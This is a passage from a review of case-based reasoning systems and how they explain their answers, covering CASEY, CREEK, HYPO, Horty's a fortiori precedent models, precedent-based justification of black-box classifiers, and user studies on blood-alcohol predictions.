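Koton calls the rules behind this procedure evidence principles. The ECG repair relies on an alternative line of evidence for the same state. Other principles cover additional evidence for a state and evidence inconsistent with it. CASEY must handle every difference this way before it accepts the match. One such difference is that Mary's explanation included her sweating and anxiety, and Oprah has neither.

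CASEY checks the differences against the causal model before it makes the repairs, so unlike CHEF, it does not test a solution after adapting it.

Solving Oprah's case also affects future retrieval. CASEY gives extra weight to the two findings that supported hypertrophy, since the causal model implies that they will help identify other patients with the condition. It also records which features tend to occur together, whether or not the model connects them. For example, the model does not use a patient's sex, although sex is related to heart disease. CASEY can learn such an association from its cases and may then predict better than the model alone. But it cannot explain the association causally, so its explanation may be poorer even when its prediction is better.

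### When the full causal model takes over

CASEY passes a patient to the Heart Failure program when it finds no similar past patient, when a difference rules out the match, or when the user rejects its solution. The Heart Failure program then builds an explanation from scratch, and CASEY stores the result as a new case that it can use for similar patients later, which is faster than building another explanation.

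This arrangement is one answer to a question that Szolovits and Pauker raise about medical programs in general in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*. They want a program to save complex reasoning for complex patients, but it first has to recognise which patients are complex. ABEL, an earlier program for disorders of the body's acids and salts, had a model with five levels of detail. It started at the simplest level and went deeper when a finding did not fit. Szolovits and Pauker report that almost any unexpected finding sent it straight to the deepest level, which required the most computation.

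CASEY compares the new patient with a past patient, so an unusual finding causes no trouble if the past patient had it too. But CASEY may miss a complication that neither record mentions. If the new patient, Oprah, had a second disease that no recorded feature reflected, she would look just as similar to the past patient, Mary, and CASEY would not run the full model.

CASEY saves a lot of work when the match holds. Koton (1988), in *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, reports that it reaches the same solution as the causal model with, on average, about a hundredth of the effort. Koton (1993), in *Combining Causal Models and Case-Based Reasoning*, explains that the effort depends on how much the new patient differs from the old one and hardly at all on how complicated their conditions are. Because CASEY can repair an old explanation to fit a new patient, Mary's explanation saves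 work on patients who merely resemble her as well as on identical ones.

"The same solution" means the same as the Heart Failure program's, though, so if that program was wrong about a patient, CASEY would be wrong in the same way. Koton considers CASEY's most serious limitation to be inherited from the model, which cannot represent two states that jointly cause a third. Szolovits and Pauker give an example of why interactions matter. If one disease raises the concentration of a substance in the blood and another lowers it, a patient with both may have a normal reading. They add that such interactions are common because most identifiable diseases lead to treatment, which aims partly to cancel out their effects.

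The speed figure also depends on finding a close match. Early tests of CASEY used a case base of only forty patients, and the developers later collected 240 for a larger test. In *Case-based Reasoning for Medical Knowledge-based Systems*, Schmidt and Gierl call CASEY's general-purpose repair methods ambitious but say they could not handle every difference between patients, because heart failure involves so many features. This is compatible with Koton's result, since CASEY uses the slower program for patients it can't match, so a hospital with more varied patients would save less time.

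CASEY's explanation is a causal account of Oprah's own condition that links each physiological state to her findings, whereas case-based programs usually present a past case. A doctor can check this account without knowing about Mary. It justifies the diagnosis of hypertrophy better than Mary's record would, because it shows which findings support that diagnosis in Oprah. But it is less transparent about where the diagnosis came from. CASEY took hypertrophy from Mary's case, then checked that Oprah's findings supported it. A doctor who knew this might look harder for explanations that fit Oprah but not Mary. Showing Mary's case and the list of differences next to the causal account would both justify the diagnosis and show where it came from.

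### CREEK: cases inside a semantic network

Agnar Aamodt developed CREEK at the University of Trondheim for open domains with weak theories. CASEY consults a causal model that belongs to a separate program, whereas CREEK stores its cases, rules and causal knowledge in a single semantic network. A finding in a case is also a concept in the network, linked to other concepts. If a case mentions a nurse, CREEK can follow the links to what nurses in general do and what information they use.

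CREEK reasons in three stages called activate, explain and focus. It first activates the parts of the network that are relevant to the query, including past cases that share the query's findings. It then uses the relations in the network to explain which of those cases match. Finally, it focuses on the case with the best explanation for the task. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the main role of general knowledge in CREEK is to support case-based reasoning in this way, but the rules and causal models can also solve a problem on their own if no case is suitable.

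Each finding has two numbers that guide the choice of cases. Predictive strength measures how well the finding distinguishes a case from others, and criticality measures how much it matters if the finding is missing. In the hearing example, the dip at 4 kHz would have high predictive strength because it is uncommon in other disorders. Exposure to noise would have high criticality because a diagnosis of noise damage makes little sense without it, but low predictive strength because many people who work in noisy places have other hearing problems or none. A knowledge-light formula with one weight per feature can't represent the two measures separately.

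Kofod-Petersen and colleagues used CREEK in a system for hospital wards that was meant to recognise the kind of situation taking place and respond to what the staff needed, without waiting for instructions. Each case therefore describes a situation, not a patient. In their example, CREEK matches a new situation with a known one. One is at 10:02 and the other at 10:40, but the case names do not make clear which is which. Both situations involve the same nurse, a group leader and someone responsible for the examination.

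They show how CREEK's displays serve three of the five goals that a user may have for an explanation:

| Goal | What the user can see | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The paths in the network that connect the new case with the past case | A path runs from the new situation through its context to the nurse, and from the nurse to the known situation |
| Justification | Why two findings count as similar when they are not identical | The times are 95% similar |
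| Conceptualisation | The concepts in the network and their relations | The nurse uses information about family and social issues, has the role of group leader and is in a doctor's office |

CREEK did not yet support relevance or learning. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues planned to work on relevance next, because they considered learning important mainly for tutoring systems.

The similarity of the times shows how a justification can expose a flaw in the program. CREEK stored times as whole numbers, so 10:02 became 1002 and 10:40 became 1040. The formula for numeric features in the drink-driving example gives 94% for those numbers, close to CREEK's figure, but 90% if it uses actual minutes. The problem is worse when two times fall on either side of the hour. As whole numbers, 10:59 and 11:00 are 41 units apart, so they count as less similar than 10:02 and 10:40, which are 38 units and 38 minutes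 apart. A user who saw a score of 94% for two times a minute apart would have reason to question how the program compares times. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that the representation is incorrect but consider it good enough for matching.

The displays would probably suit a developer better than a nurse. They are diagrams of the network in which cases have names such as "US_V_OL9_1302_Car", and the user has to trace the connections. They also explain mainly why the system recognised a situation, while someone on a ward may care more about why it then acted as it did. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues point out that users of such systems mostly encounter their behaviour and may not be looking at a screen, so explanations would have to reach them another way. Their paper demonstrates the displays on one pair of cases and does not test them on hospital staff.

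### The price of a domain model

The explanations from all three programs give information that a similarity score cannot. They show why two different jobs count as the same, why Oprah's diagnosis still holds without Mary's ECG pattern, and what connects two situations on a ward. Each explanation uses knowledge that is not in the past case, and that knowledge takes a lot of work to obtain.

To develop the ward system's knowledge model, researchers carried out an ethnographic study of how people worked at a university hospital. CASEY avoided such work because the Heart Failure program already existed, but that program was itself still a research project. Six years after Koton's first papers on CASEY, the program's developers were still adding to its reasoning about time and the severity of disease. Long, Naimi and Criscitiello (1994), in *Evaluation of a New Method for Cardiovascular Reasoning*,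 asked five cardiologists to review the new version's reasoning, with two analysing each case.

Some domains have no adequate model. Szolovits and Pauker write that much of medicine is still so mysterious that even moderately accurate models are impossible to build. In better-understood areas, such as the circulation of the blood, the models need more detail than a clinic can supply. Entering the data was also laborious. A CASEY record contained about 40 features, and Szolovits and Pauker note that clinicians usually had to type in patients' details by hand, often in a different format and vocabulary for each program.

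Lockheed faced similar limits when it built a case-based program to help its staff load an autoclave, a large oven that treats aircraft parts. According to Aamodt and Plaza, there was no theory of how to do this well, and the knowledge was in the heads of a few experienced people. The program could hardly give knowledge-intensive explanations, but it could still use past loads that had succeeded or failed. It went into regular use in 1990.

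Case-based programs can also be expensive to build. The shipbuilding division of General Dynamics spent five person-years on a rule-based program for choosing valves, but the program was brittle and hard to maintain. The division then spent another five person-years on a case-based replacement, even though the developers could use the old rules to organise the new cases. Aamodt and Plaza put the total cost at $750,000 and the savings at $240,000 in less than a year.

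Adaptation requires especially extensive domain knowledge. Schmidt and Gierl argue that specific adaptation rules have to cover every important difference between a new case and a past one, and that medical cases usually have too many features for anyone to write a complete set.

A wrong model may also do more harm than no model. If a program shows only a past case, users know they have to judge its relevance themselves. If it also gives a causal explanation of why the case is relevant, they may stop looking for differences that the model leaves out. An audiologist would probably notice that PROTOS had ignored ear protection, but the patient might not. These explanations are therefore safest with experts, who are also most able to manage without them.

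### Cheaper sources of knowledge

One way to reduce the effort is to learn the general knowledge from the cases. Aamodt and Plaza describe several European projects of the early 1990s that took this approach. PATDEX, a program for diagnosing technical faults, has a table of weights for how relevant each feature is to each diagnosis, and it adjusts them after every success or failure. No expert has to supply a causal model. But a weight shows only how much a feature matters, so PATDEX can show an engineer that a reading is important but can't explain why.

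GS.52 learns prototypes, which are easier to read and summarize the patients with a given syndrome. A children's hospital in Munich used the program routinely for many years to diagnose dysmorphic syndromes, which are combinations of physical abnormalities that occur together. A doctor picks a syndrome and some typical patients, and GS.52 works out which features are relevant and how often they occur. In one prototype, 77% of the patients grew slowly after birth, 67% had a mildly small head and 46% had full cheeks.

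A prototype also makes adaptation easier. Each child's record has 40 to 130 features, too many for a program to account for every difference between two children. A prototype usually has no more than 20. GS.52 ranks the prototypes by their similarity to the new patient, then checks the most likely ones against a few general rules. The program covers about 230 diagnoses, and Schmidt and Gierl report that the correct one was always among the first ten and usually came first.

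The percentages could help a doctor see why GS.52 suggested a syndrome, and they come directly from real patients. Unlike CASEY's model of heart failure, they don't explain what causes the features to occur together. The choice of similarity measure also affects what an explanation would contain. When Schmidt and Gierl compared two measures on patients with trisomy 21 (Down's syndrome), the better one ignored any feature of the patient that was missing from the prototype. An explanation that followed this measure faithfully would therefore omit those features, although a doctor might want to know about them before accepting the diagnosis.

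Schmidt and Gierl's own program for intensive care, ICONS, does not adapt past cases. It reduces 13 measured and 33 calculated values to a daily assessment of the patient's kidney function, then searches for past patients whose kidney function followed a similar course. To show more than one possible outcome, it divides the past patients into nine groups according to what happened over the next three days and retrieves at most one from each group. The doctor sees the current patient's course beside the similar ones and decides which of them is relevant. Schmidt and Gierl chose this design because medical knowledge of the kidney was incomplete and patients could differ in too many ways for a program to adapt one patient's course to another. They also cite evidence that doctors want information about similar patients but prefer to do the reasoning themselves.

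## HYPO: citing legal precedents for and against

Lawyers reason from past cases against an opponent who is looking for cases that support the other side. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, imitates this contest. A user enters the facts of a dispute, and the program finds precedents that help each side and builds arguments for both, but doesn't decide who should win. Ashley (1988), in *Modelling Legal Argument*, calls this approach "adversarial, case-based reasoning". Bench-Capon, looking back after thirty years, considers HYPO the most influential project in AI and law.

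HYPO covers American trade-secret law. In a typical dispute, a company (the plaintiff) claims that a competitor (the defendant) misused confidential information about one of the plaintiff's products. No single rule settles these disputes, so courts weigh the facts that favour each side.

### Facts that take sides

A factor is a legally relevant fact that tends to favour one side. If the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, that helps the plaintiff. If anyone could discover the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering), that helps the defendant.

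Other facts are a matter of degree, and HYPO represents them as dimensions. A dimension is a range of values, from those that favour one side to those that favour the other. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, describe two of HYPO's dimensions in simplified form. The first is the plaintiff's security measures, which range from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and restrictions on visitors, to restrictions on the company's employees. Each step helps the plaintiff. The second is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and each additional outsider helps the defendant.

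A dimension therefore has a direction, unlike the similarity formula for the drinkers. HYPO would treat a drinker who had one unit more than the driver and a drinker who had one unit less as opposite kinds of evidence.

### Which precedents are most on point

HYPO ranks precedents by which relevant facts they share with the new dispute. A precedent is "most on point" if no other precedent with the same winner shares all of those facts and at least one more. Prakken and Ratsma made up the following example, based on HYPO's subject matter, with two precedents and six factors. The letter after each factor shows whether it favours the plaintiff (P) or the defendant (D).

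| Factor | Precedent 1 | Precedent 2 | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff (P) | Yes | No | No |
| Defendant bribed an employee (P) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures (P) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information was obtainable elsewhere (D) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product could be reverse-engineered (D) | No | No | Yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders (D) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
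| Winner | Plaintiff | Defendant | ? |

Precedent 1 shares the security measures and the disclosure with the new dispute, while Precedent 2 shares the bribery and the disclosure. Neither set of shared factors contains the other, so neither precedent is more on point. A precedent that shared only the disclosure would rank below both, and one that shared all three of these factors would rank above both.

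This ordering leaves many precedents unranked against each other, whereas a similarity score ranks almost all of them. If a program gave the six factors equal weight and counted matches, precedent 2 would score 3/6 and precedent 1 would score 2/6. Precedent 2 would be the nearest neighbour, and a program that copied its outcome would decide for the defendant. A user who saw only that case would not learn that the plaintiff also had a supporting precedent.

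### Cite, respond, rebut

HYPO's arguments have three parts. If the plaintiff goes first in the example, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff cites precedent 1. The plaintiff in that case had taken security measures and won, despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders. The same is true of the new plaintiff, who should therefore win as well.
2. The defendant distinguishes precedent 1, which means pointing out differences that make it a poor guide. The earlier defendant had deceived the plaintiff, and the new defendant did not. The new product can also be reverse-engineered. The defendant then cites precedent 2 as a counterexample, because the defendant in that case had bribed an employee and still won.
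3. The plaintiff rebuts by distinguishing precedent 2. The earlier plaintiff had taken no security measures, and the information was obtainable elsewhere. Neither is true in the new dispute.

Only some differences are useful for distinguishing a precedent. In precedent 1, the information was obtainable elsewhere, which weakened the plaintiff's case. The new plaintiff doesn't have that weakness, so the defendant gains nothing by pointing out the difference. *Arguing With Cases (1997)* sorts the factors of two cases by whether they are shared and which side they help. This classification, "rather than any notion of closeness", determines how a lawyer can use a precedent.

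Dimensions make the exchange more precise. Suppose the plaintiff disclosed its secret to 20 outsiders in precedent 1 and won, to five in precedent 2 and lost, and to ten in the new dispute. The new plaintiff can argue that the plaintiff in precedent 1 won despite telling twice as many people. The defendant can reply that the plaintiff in precedent 2 lost after telling only half as many. A yes-or-no factor for disclosure would treat all three cases the same.

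HYPO can also suggest hypotheticals, which vary the facts to strengthen or weaken one side's argument. A lawyer might ask whether the plaintiff would still have a claim after telling the secret to a thousand people. Similar questions would help the driver in the earlier example, who might want to know how many more units would change the answer.

Vincent Aleven's CATO, a successor to HYPO, gives lawyers more ways to argue about the differences between cases. It organises factors in a hierarchy under more abstract ones, so a side can play down a distinction by arguing that two factors fall under the same abstract factor. The plaintiff could reply that bribery and deception are both questionable ways to obtain a secret. The defendant can use the same hierarchy to emphasise a difference.

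Such a program shows the user the best precedents for each side and the main objections to them. This is harder to evaluate than one similar case, and a person without legal training may struggle to judge which side has the better argument. But the program gives the user a reason to doubt each precedent, which users of a retrieve-and-propose system have to find for themselves.

### When a precedent binds

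HYPO shows what lawyers can say about a precedent but not when a court has to follow one. John Horty, a philosopher, proposed a formal answer based on *a fortiori* reasoning: if a party won with a weaker case, a party with a stronger case must win too. In what Horty calls the result model, a past case c forces a decision for side s in a new dispute F if s won c and two conditions hold:

pro(c) ⊆ pro(F) and con(F) ⊆ con(c)

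Here pro is the set of factors that favour s, con is the set of factors that favour the opponent, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor favouring the opponent that the precedent lacked.

Suppose a plaintiff won a case in which f1 and f2 favoured the plaintiff and f3 favoured the defendant. In the new disputes below, f4 also favours the plaintiff and f5 the defendant.

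| For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Does the precedent force a win for the plaintiff? |
|---|---|---|
| f1, f2, f4 | f3 | Yes, because f4 only makes the plaintiff's case stronger |
| f1, f2 | None | Yes, because the defendant's case is weaker without f3 |
| f1, f2, f4 | f3, f5 | No, because f5 is new |
| f1, f4 | f3 | No, because f2 is missing |

In the last two disputes the plaintiff may still win, but the precedent does not settle the matter. Perhaps f4 matters far more than f5, but the rule has no weights to compare them. Omitting weights spares the designer arbitrary choices about how much each feature counts, but it leaves many disputes open. In the trade-secret example, neither precedent binds the court.

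For dimensions, the new dispute must be at least as favourable to the winning side as the precedent on every one. The rule works outside law as well. Among the drinkers, case A forces the answer "under" for the driver, who drank less, weighs more and ate the same kind of meal. Case B, the nearest neighbour, does not, because B drank less than the driver. This explains why A seemed the more persuasive case to show. (A is also a marginal case, one nearer to the boundary between outcomes than the query.)

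Horty also proposed a reason model, in which each precedent records the factors the judge considered sufficient for the decision. If the judge in the example had ruled that f1 alone outweighed f3, the precedent would also bind in the last dispute in the table. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers (2022)* treats the result model as the special case in which the reason consists of all the winner's factors.

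The result model assumes that each factor favours the same side whatever the other facts are. In Prakken and Sartor's 1998 counterexample, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they are a reason to go. A dimension also can't represent a feature such as blood pressure, for which both low and high values may point to disease.

Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models (2025)* gives an example from trade-secret law. A plaintiff who had taken security measures won, although the product could be reverse-engineered and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Another plaintiff, who had taken the same measures and whose product could also be reverse-engineered, lost despite having disclosed nothing and been deceived. The second plaintiff had the stronger case, so the two decisions are inconsistent. In a new dispute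 with only the security measures and a product that can be reverse-engineered, the first precedent forces a win for the plaintiff and the second a win for the defendant. As its title suggests, the paper adds time and jurisdiction to the formal model. A lawyer would expect both to matter, since a later decision or a higher court may take priority.

### Training data as precedents

Prakken and Ratsma apply precedent to machine-learning models that sort people or things into two classes. They treat each training example, whose outcome is known, as a decided case, and the model's answer to a new query as a decision that needs a defence. Their method needs only the training data, the model's answer and the class that each feature favours, so the model itself can be a black box. In their experiments, they used correlations in the data to determine which class each feature favours.

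The explanation is an argument between a proponent, who defends the model's answer, and an opponent. Suppose a model predicts that the plaintiff will win the trade-secret dispute. The proponent cites precedent 1, and the opponent objects that the new dispute lacks the deception in that precedent and adds reverse engineering. The proponent can reply that bribery is a substitute for deception, and that reverse engineering is a substitute for the information being obtainable elsewhere, since outsiders could get hold of it either way. With both substitutions, precedent 1 has exactly the same factors as the new dispute, and the proponent can use this altered precedent to answer the opponent's counterexample.

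The user can then see what they would have to accept for the prediction to follow from precedent. If they think that bribery is less serious than deception, they have a specific reason to question the prediction. There are three possible results:

- If a precedent already forces the model's answer, the precedent is enough to justify it.
- If the precedents force neither answer, the argument shows which assumptions would make the model's answer binding.
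- If the precedents force only the opposite answer, anyone who accepts the model's answer has to accept a conflict with a past case.

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent wins in all three situations, provided that there is at least one precedent to cite and a reply to every objection. Their result depends on letting the proponent say that a difference doesn't matter without giving a reason. If the model had predicted a win for the defendant, the method would have defended that prediction too. A successful defence is therefore no evidence that a prediction is right, so users need to look at how much the proponent had to assume.

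Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three datasets, which cover edible and poisonous mushrooms, telecoms customers who stay or leave, and students whom a master's programme admits or refuses.

| | Mushrooms | Customers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Average number of "best" precedents per query | 82 | 77 | 106 |
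| Queries with a precedent that forces the correct answer | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

A case is consistent if no other case forces the opposite outcome for it. More than half the customers were inconsistent, but removing the 11% of cases that caused the most conflicts made the rest consistent. Conflicts arise more easily in large collections. In a random sample of only 500 customers, 84% were consistent.

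The last row of the table shows a problem for HYPO-style debate. In over 90% of queries, the proponent can cite a precedent with no relevant differences, so the opponent has nothing to distinguish. At most, the opponent can cite an equally strong precedent for the other side. The choice of precedent is also rather arbitrary when dozens of precedents tie for best.

Prakken and Ratsma also applied the method to the predictions of real classifiers. Among the students, a precedent forced the predicted answer for 95% of correct predictions but only 69% of incorrect ones, so the lack of such a precedent is a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong. Among all the telecoms customers, the figures were 97% and 94%, so a manager who saw a binding precedent would learn almost nothing about whether the prediction was right, even though the argument would look unanswerable.

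Knowing that a case is inconsistent was more informative. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the best classifier for the customer data scored 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones. Prakken and Ratsma suggest telling users about such conflicts and showing them cases with the opposite outcome. They did not test their explanations on users, and thought an explanation with all 22 features of a mushroom probably needed shortening.

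### Precedents that justify without binding

Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, simplified this method and partly solved the problem of too many precedents. Under the original definition, a precedent could count as best even if another had fewer relevant differences, which are features on which the new case falls short of the precedent. Their definition selects the precedents with the fewest relevant differences and, among those, the ones that match the new case exactly on the most features. This reduced the average number of best precedents to 5.6 for the mushrooms, 2.1 for the customers and 2.6 for the students. They call the new definition "somewhat ad-hoc".

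They also distinguish precedents that force a decision from those that only justify it. Suppose a court has judged a 45-year-old man with four previous offences to be at high risk of reoffending. If risk falls with age and rises with previous offences, that decision forces the same judgement for a 30-year-old man with five. If the man in the precedent had been 25, it would not force that judgement, because the new man is older and so appears less risky in that respect. Someone could still argue that the fifth offence compensates for the five extra years, and if the user accepts this, the precedent justifies the judgement without forcing it.

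A justification relation is any relation between cases that includes all the pairs in which one case forces the other. It may also include pairs in which the better features make up for the worse ones. Van Woerkom and colleagues proved that the proponent has a winning strategy from a given precedent exactly when the precedent justifies the answer in this sense. A program can therefore check whether the relation holds between two cases without playing out the whole argument.

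The result depends on the designer's judgement about which compensations to allow. Prakken and Ratsma allowed all of them in their experiments. Van Woerkom and colleagues add that a sensible rule may have to take the precedent into account. For example, an extra offence might make up for an age difference of five years but not thirty.

### How often precedents conflict

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) measured consistency in a wider range of data. They compared two ways of finding each feature's direction. One uses the feature's correlation with the outcome, and the other uses logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the features together.

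| Dataset | Cases | Consistent, using correlation | Consistent, using logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Telecoms customers | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Students | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, relabelled by a rule | 907 | 100% | 100% |

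The customer data went from 59% to 96% consistent for the same customers. (Prakken and Ratsma's figure of 48% included duplicate records.) A conflict between precedents may therefore reflect a mistake about which outcome a feature favors rather than a real disagreement between past outcomes.

The welfare data concern a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient, but beyond that distance if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance has no fixed direction. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance and two other features that had no direction of their own, the data became fully consistent.

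The COMPAS data are the most relevant to real decisions, since the mushroom, customer and student data are at least partly artificial. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores people's risk of reoffending, and journalists at ProPublica published records of people it had assessed. Van Woerkom and colleagues ignored the program's scores. They described each person by age, sex, criminal record and time in detention, and used whether the person reoffended within two years as the outcome. Only 473 of the 5,873 cases were consistent.

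Two people account for much of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend. By the *a fortiori* rule, nobody who looks less risky on every feature should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who reoffended. Her case conflicts with roughly 2,300 others in which the person looked at least as risky but did not reoffend.

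Van Woerkom and colleagues then kept only age and previous offences and replaced the real outcomes with a simple rule's predictions. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. The conflicts disappeared, and six cases were enough to force the outcomes of all the others.

The contrast suggests that the theory suits decisions better than events. A judge who rates one person as high risk has a reason to rate a riskier person the same way, but that person's reoffending does not oblige anyone else to reoffend. Much training data records events, such as a customer leaving or a patient recovering. A program can cite these events as evidence, but presenting them as precedents that require a particular answer is misleading.

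### The model's reasons and the argument's reasons

HYPO outputs the arguments themselves, so it has no hidden verdict to explain. When a black box supplies the verdict, an argument for that verdict can differ from the process that produced it. Prakken and Ratsma's method uses a more readable model to justify a black box's prediction, and they acknowledge that the justification may have nothing in common with how the black box works.

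Suppose two black boxes learned from the same trade-secret cases and both predict a win for the plaintiff. One relies on the bribery, and the other favours whichever company has more employees. If company size is among the features, the method receives the same information about both models and gives the same explanation for both, so users can't tell from the explanation which model to trust. In Kofod-Petersen and colleagues' terms, the method offers justification without transparency.

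Justification is still useful for deciding whether to act on a prediction. A lawyer may not care how a model reached its answer if the precedents support it. But someone who wants to know whether the model is biased, or whether it will work on different cases, needs to know what it relied on. Van Woerkom and colleagues warned in 2022 that a justification that doesn't reflect the model's real reasons is likely to become a rationalisation. In 2024 they suggested taking the direction of each feature from the black box instead of from the data. If the black box treated older people as riskier, the arguments would then reveal that, but not how much age mattered to a particular prediction.

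The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. She says a separate explanation model must be worse than the black box, since otherwise it could replace the black box, and that it may lead users to reject correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method makes no rival predictions, because it always defends the prediction it is given. This answers Rudin's objection as she states it, but users could still accept incorrect predictions because the defence sounds good.

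### Letting the argument decide

There is no such gap if the argument itself produces the answer. Čyras, Satoh and Toni study a method that does this in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (2016). It builds on Phan Minh Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, in which the attacks between arguments determine which ones are accepted. The arguments here are past cases and a default answer. A past case attacks another case if it has a different outcome and all of the other case's features plus at least one more, unless the features of a third case with the attacker's outcome fall between theirs.

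Čyras and colleagues illustrate the method with Bob, who wants to rent out a room for £800 to £900 a month. The room is small but en-suite, the flat is open-plan, and the building has a gym. The default answer is that Bob's price is reasonable. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A past case attacks the default, because a small room rented for a price outside Bob's range.
2. Another past case attacks that one, because a small room with an en-suite bathroom rented for a price within the range.
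3. Nothing attacks the second case, so the default survives and the program accepts Bob's price.

The explanation is faithful because it consists of the same steps that calculate the answer. It also includes an exception to an exception, which a single nearest neighbour would not show. If the case base had another small room with an en-suite bathroom in an open-plan flat, and the room rented for a price outside the range, that case would attack the en-suite case and the answer would change to no. But Bob couldn't tell from the explanation whether to ask for more or less, because the program records rents above and below his range as the same outcome.

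This method can be used without knowing which outcome a feature favors. That suits Bob's problem, since an en-suite bathroom can raise a rent into his price range or beyond it. When the directions are known, though, the method can miss a good precedent, because the new case attacks any past case with a feature that the new case lacks. In a trade-secret dispute, it would discard a past case that the plaintiff won with the same factors as in the new case plus an extra one against the plaintiff. On Horty's account, that precedent would require a decision for the new plaintiff.

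The *a fortiori* rule can also produce answers itself. Van Woerkom and colleagues cite Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, who use it as a classifier to support human decision-makers. If precedents force only one answer, the case the program cites is the reason for its answer. If they force neither or both, the program can't give an answer, and a person has to decide.

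## The blood-alcohol system: are past cases more convincing than rules?

Lawyers are trained to accept precedent as a reason for a decision, but it takes experiments to find out whether other people find past cases convincing. Leake predicted in 1996 that users would accept past cases more readily than rules. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, of Trinity College Dublin, tested this in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (2003). They built a case-based program that predicts people's blood-alcohol levels and compared its explanations with rules. Gates and Leake believe this was the first study of past cases as explanations to use human subjects.

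Drink-driving is a convenient problem for such a study because a breathalyser gives a definite answer and participants need no training to understand the question. Two of the five human-subject studies that Gates and Leake found in 2021 used this problem, and a larger one followed in 2023.

### Records from the pub

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, describe one set of records collected in Dublin pubs on a single evening in February 2005. It covers 127 people, excluding nine whose data were incomplete. Each record gives the person's weight and gender, how long they had been drinking, how many units they had drunk and what they had last eaten. A breathalyser reading of 36 or above counted as over the limit.

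The 2003 experiment took place before that evening, so it must have used other records. The 2023 experiment used 85 cases from Donal Doyle's doctoral thesis, which list a person's frame size instead of their weight. So the three experiments studied the same problem but did not necessarily use the same dataset.

The records also leave out how the blood-alcohol level changes after the test, which matters for driving. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, point out that the level keeps rising for a while after a person stops drinking, then falls. Someone who has three quick drinks just before leaving could pass a breathalyser at the door and fail it half an hour later. A past case like this would record the test result accurately but would be a bad guide for deciding whether to drive home.

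### A case, a rule or nothing

Cunningham and colleagues showed 37 people descriptions of pub visits, including how long each visit lasted and how much the person drank. Each description came with a prediction of whether the person was over the limit. The prediction appeared with a past case, a rule or no explanation, and participants rated how convincing it was. Predictions with cases scored higher than predictions with rules, by a margin too large to put down to chance.

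The invented drinkers from earlier show how the two kinds of explanation differ. The driver has drunk 5 units, weighs 80 kg and has eaten a full meal, and the program predicts "under". A rule-based explanation, also invented, might be that people who drink fewer than 6 units with a full meal are under the limit. The driver may wonder where the 6 comes from and whether the rule holds for someone who weighs 80 kg. With case A, the driver sees a slightly lighter person who drank 7 units and was still under the limit.

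Nugent and Cunningham suggest several reasons why past cases might convince people more than rules. Users seldom doubt that a recorded event took place, though they may doubt a rule. A case also has the same form however complicated the problem is, while the rules needed to describe a complicated model accurately can become too long to read. People also already explain things to each other by analogy.

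The first of these reasons has a drawback, because a past case is evidence from only one person, while a rule that a program derives from 85 drinkers summarises all of them. A true case may still be a fluke, so people could find a case more convincing than a rule even when the rule is better evidence.

Nugent and Cunningham also warn that novices may not see why a case is relevant, because they may lack the domain knowledge built into the similarity measure. Most adults know roughly how drink, food and body size interact, but few know which features matter for diagnosing a dysmorphic syndrome, the task GS.52 performed.

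For this reason the result may not extend far beyond alcohol. Nugent and Cunningham, one of whom ran the 2003 experiment, cite it to support the claim that cases are more convincing than rules "in some domains". A year later, Cummins and Bridge cite it for the broader claim that users favour precedents over rules. The evidence fits the narrower claim better, since it comes from 37 people and one familiar problem. Better rules might also have changed the outcome. A rule that included weight and drinking time would answer some of the driver's doubts, though it would take longer to read.

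### The price of a warning

A program that presents every prediction as certain will sometimes mislead people. In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) tried to make case-based explanations show uncertainty. Their system gives the user a past case, a short text about how that case differs from the query, and a measure of its confidence in the prediction. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the system adds a second case with the opposite outcome and describes how the feature values in both cases affect the classification.

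The text might point out that the person in case A drank more and weighed less than the driver, both of which make a person more likely to be over the limit. If the system were unsure, it would also show a case like C, where the person was over the limit.

The designer has to decide where to put the threshold. Suppose that a program makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right. These figures are invented:

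| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with a warning | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong predictions with a warning | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong predictions without a warning | 14 | 4 |
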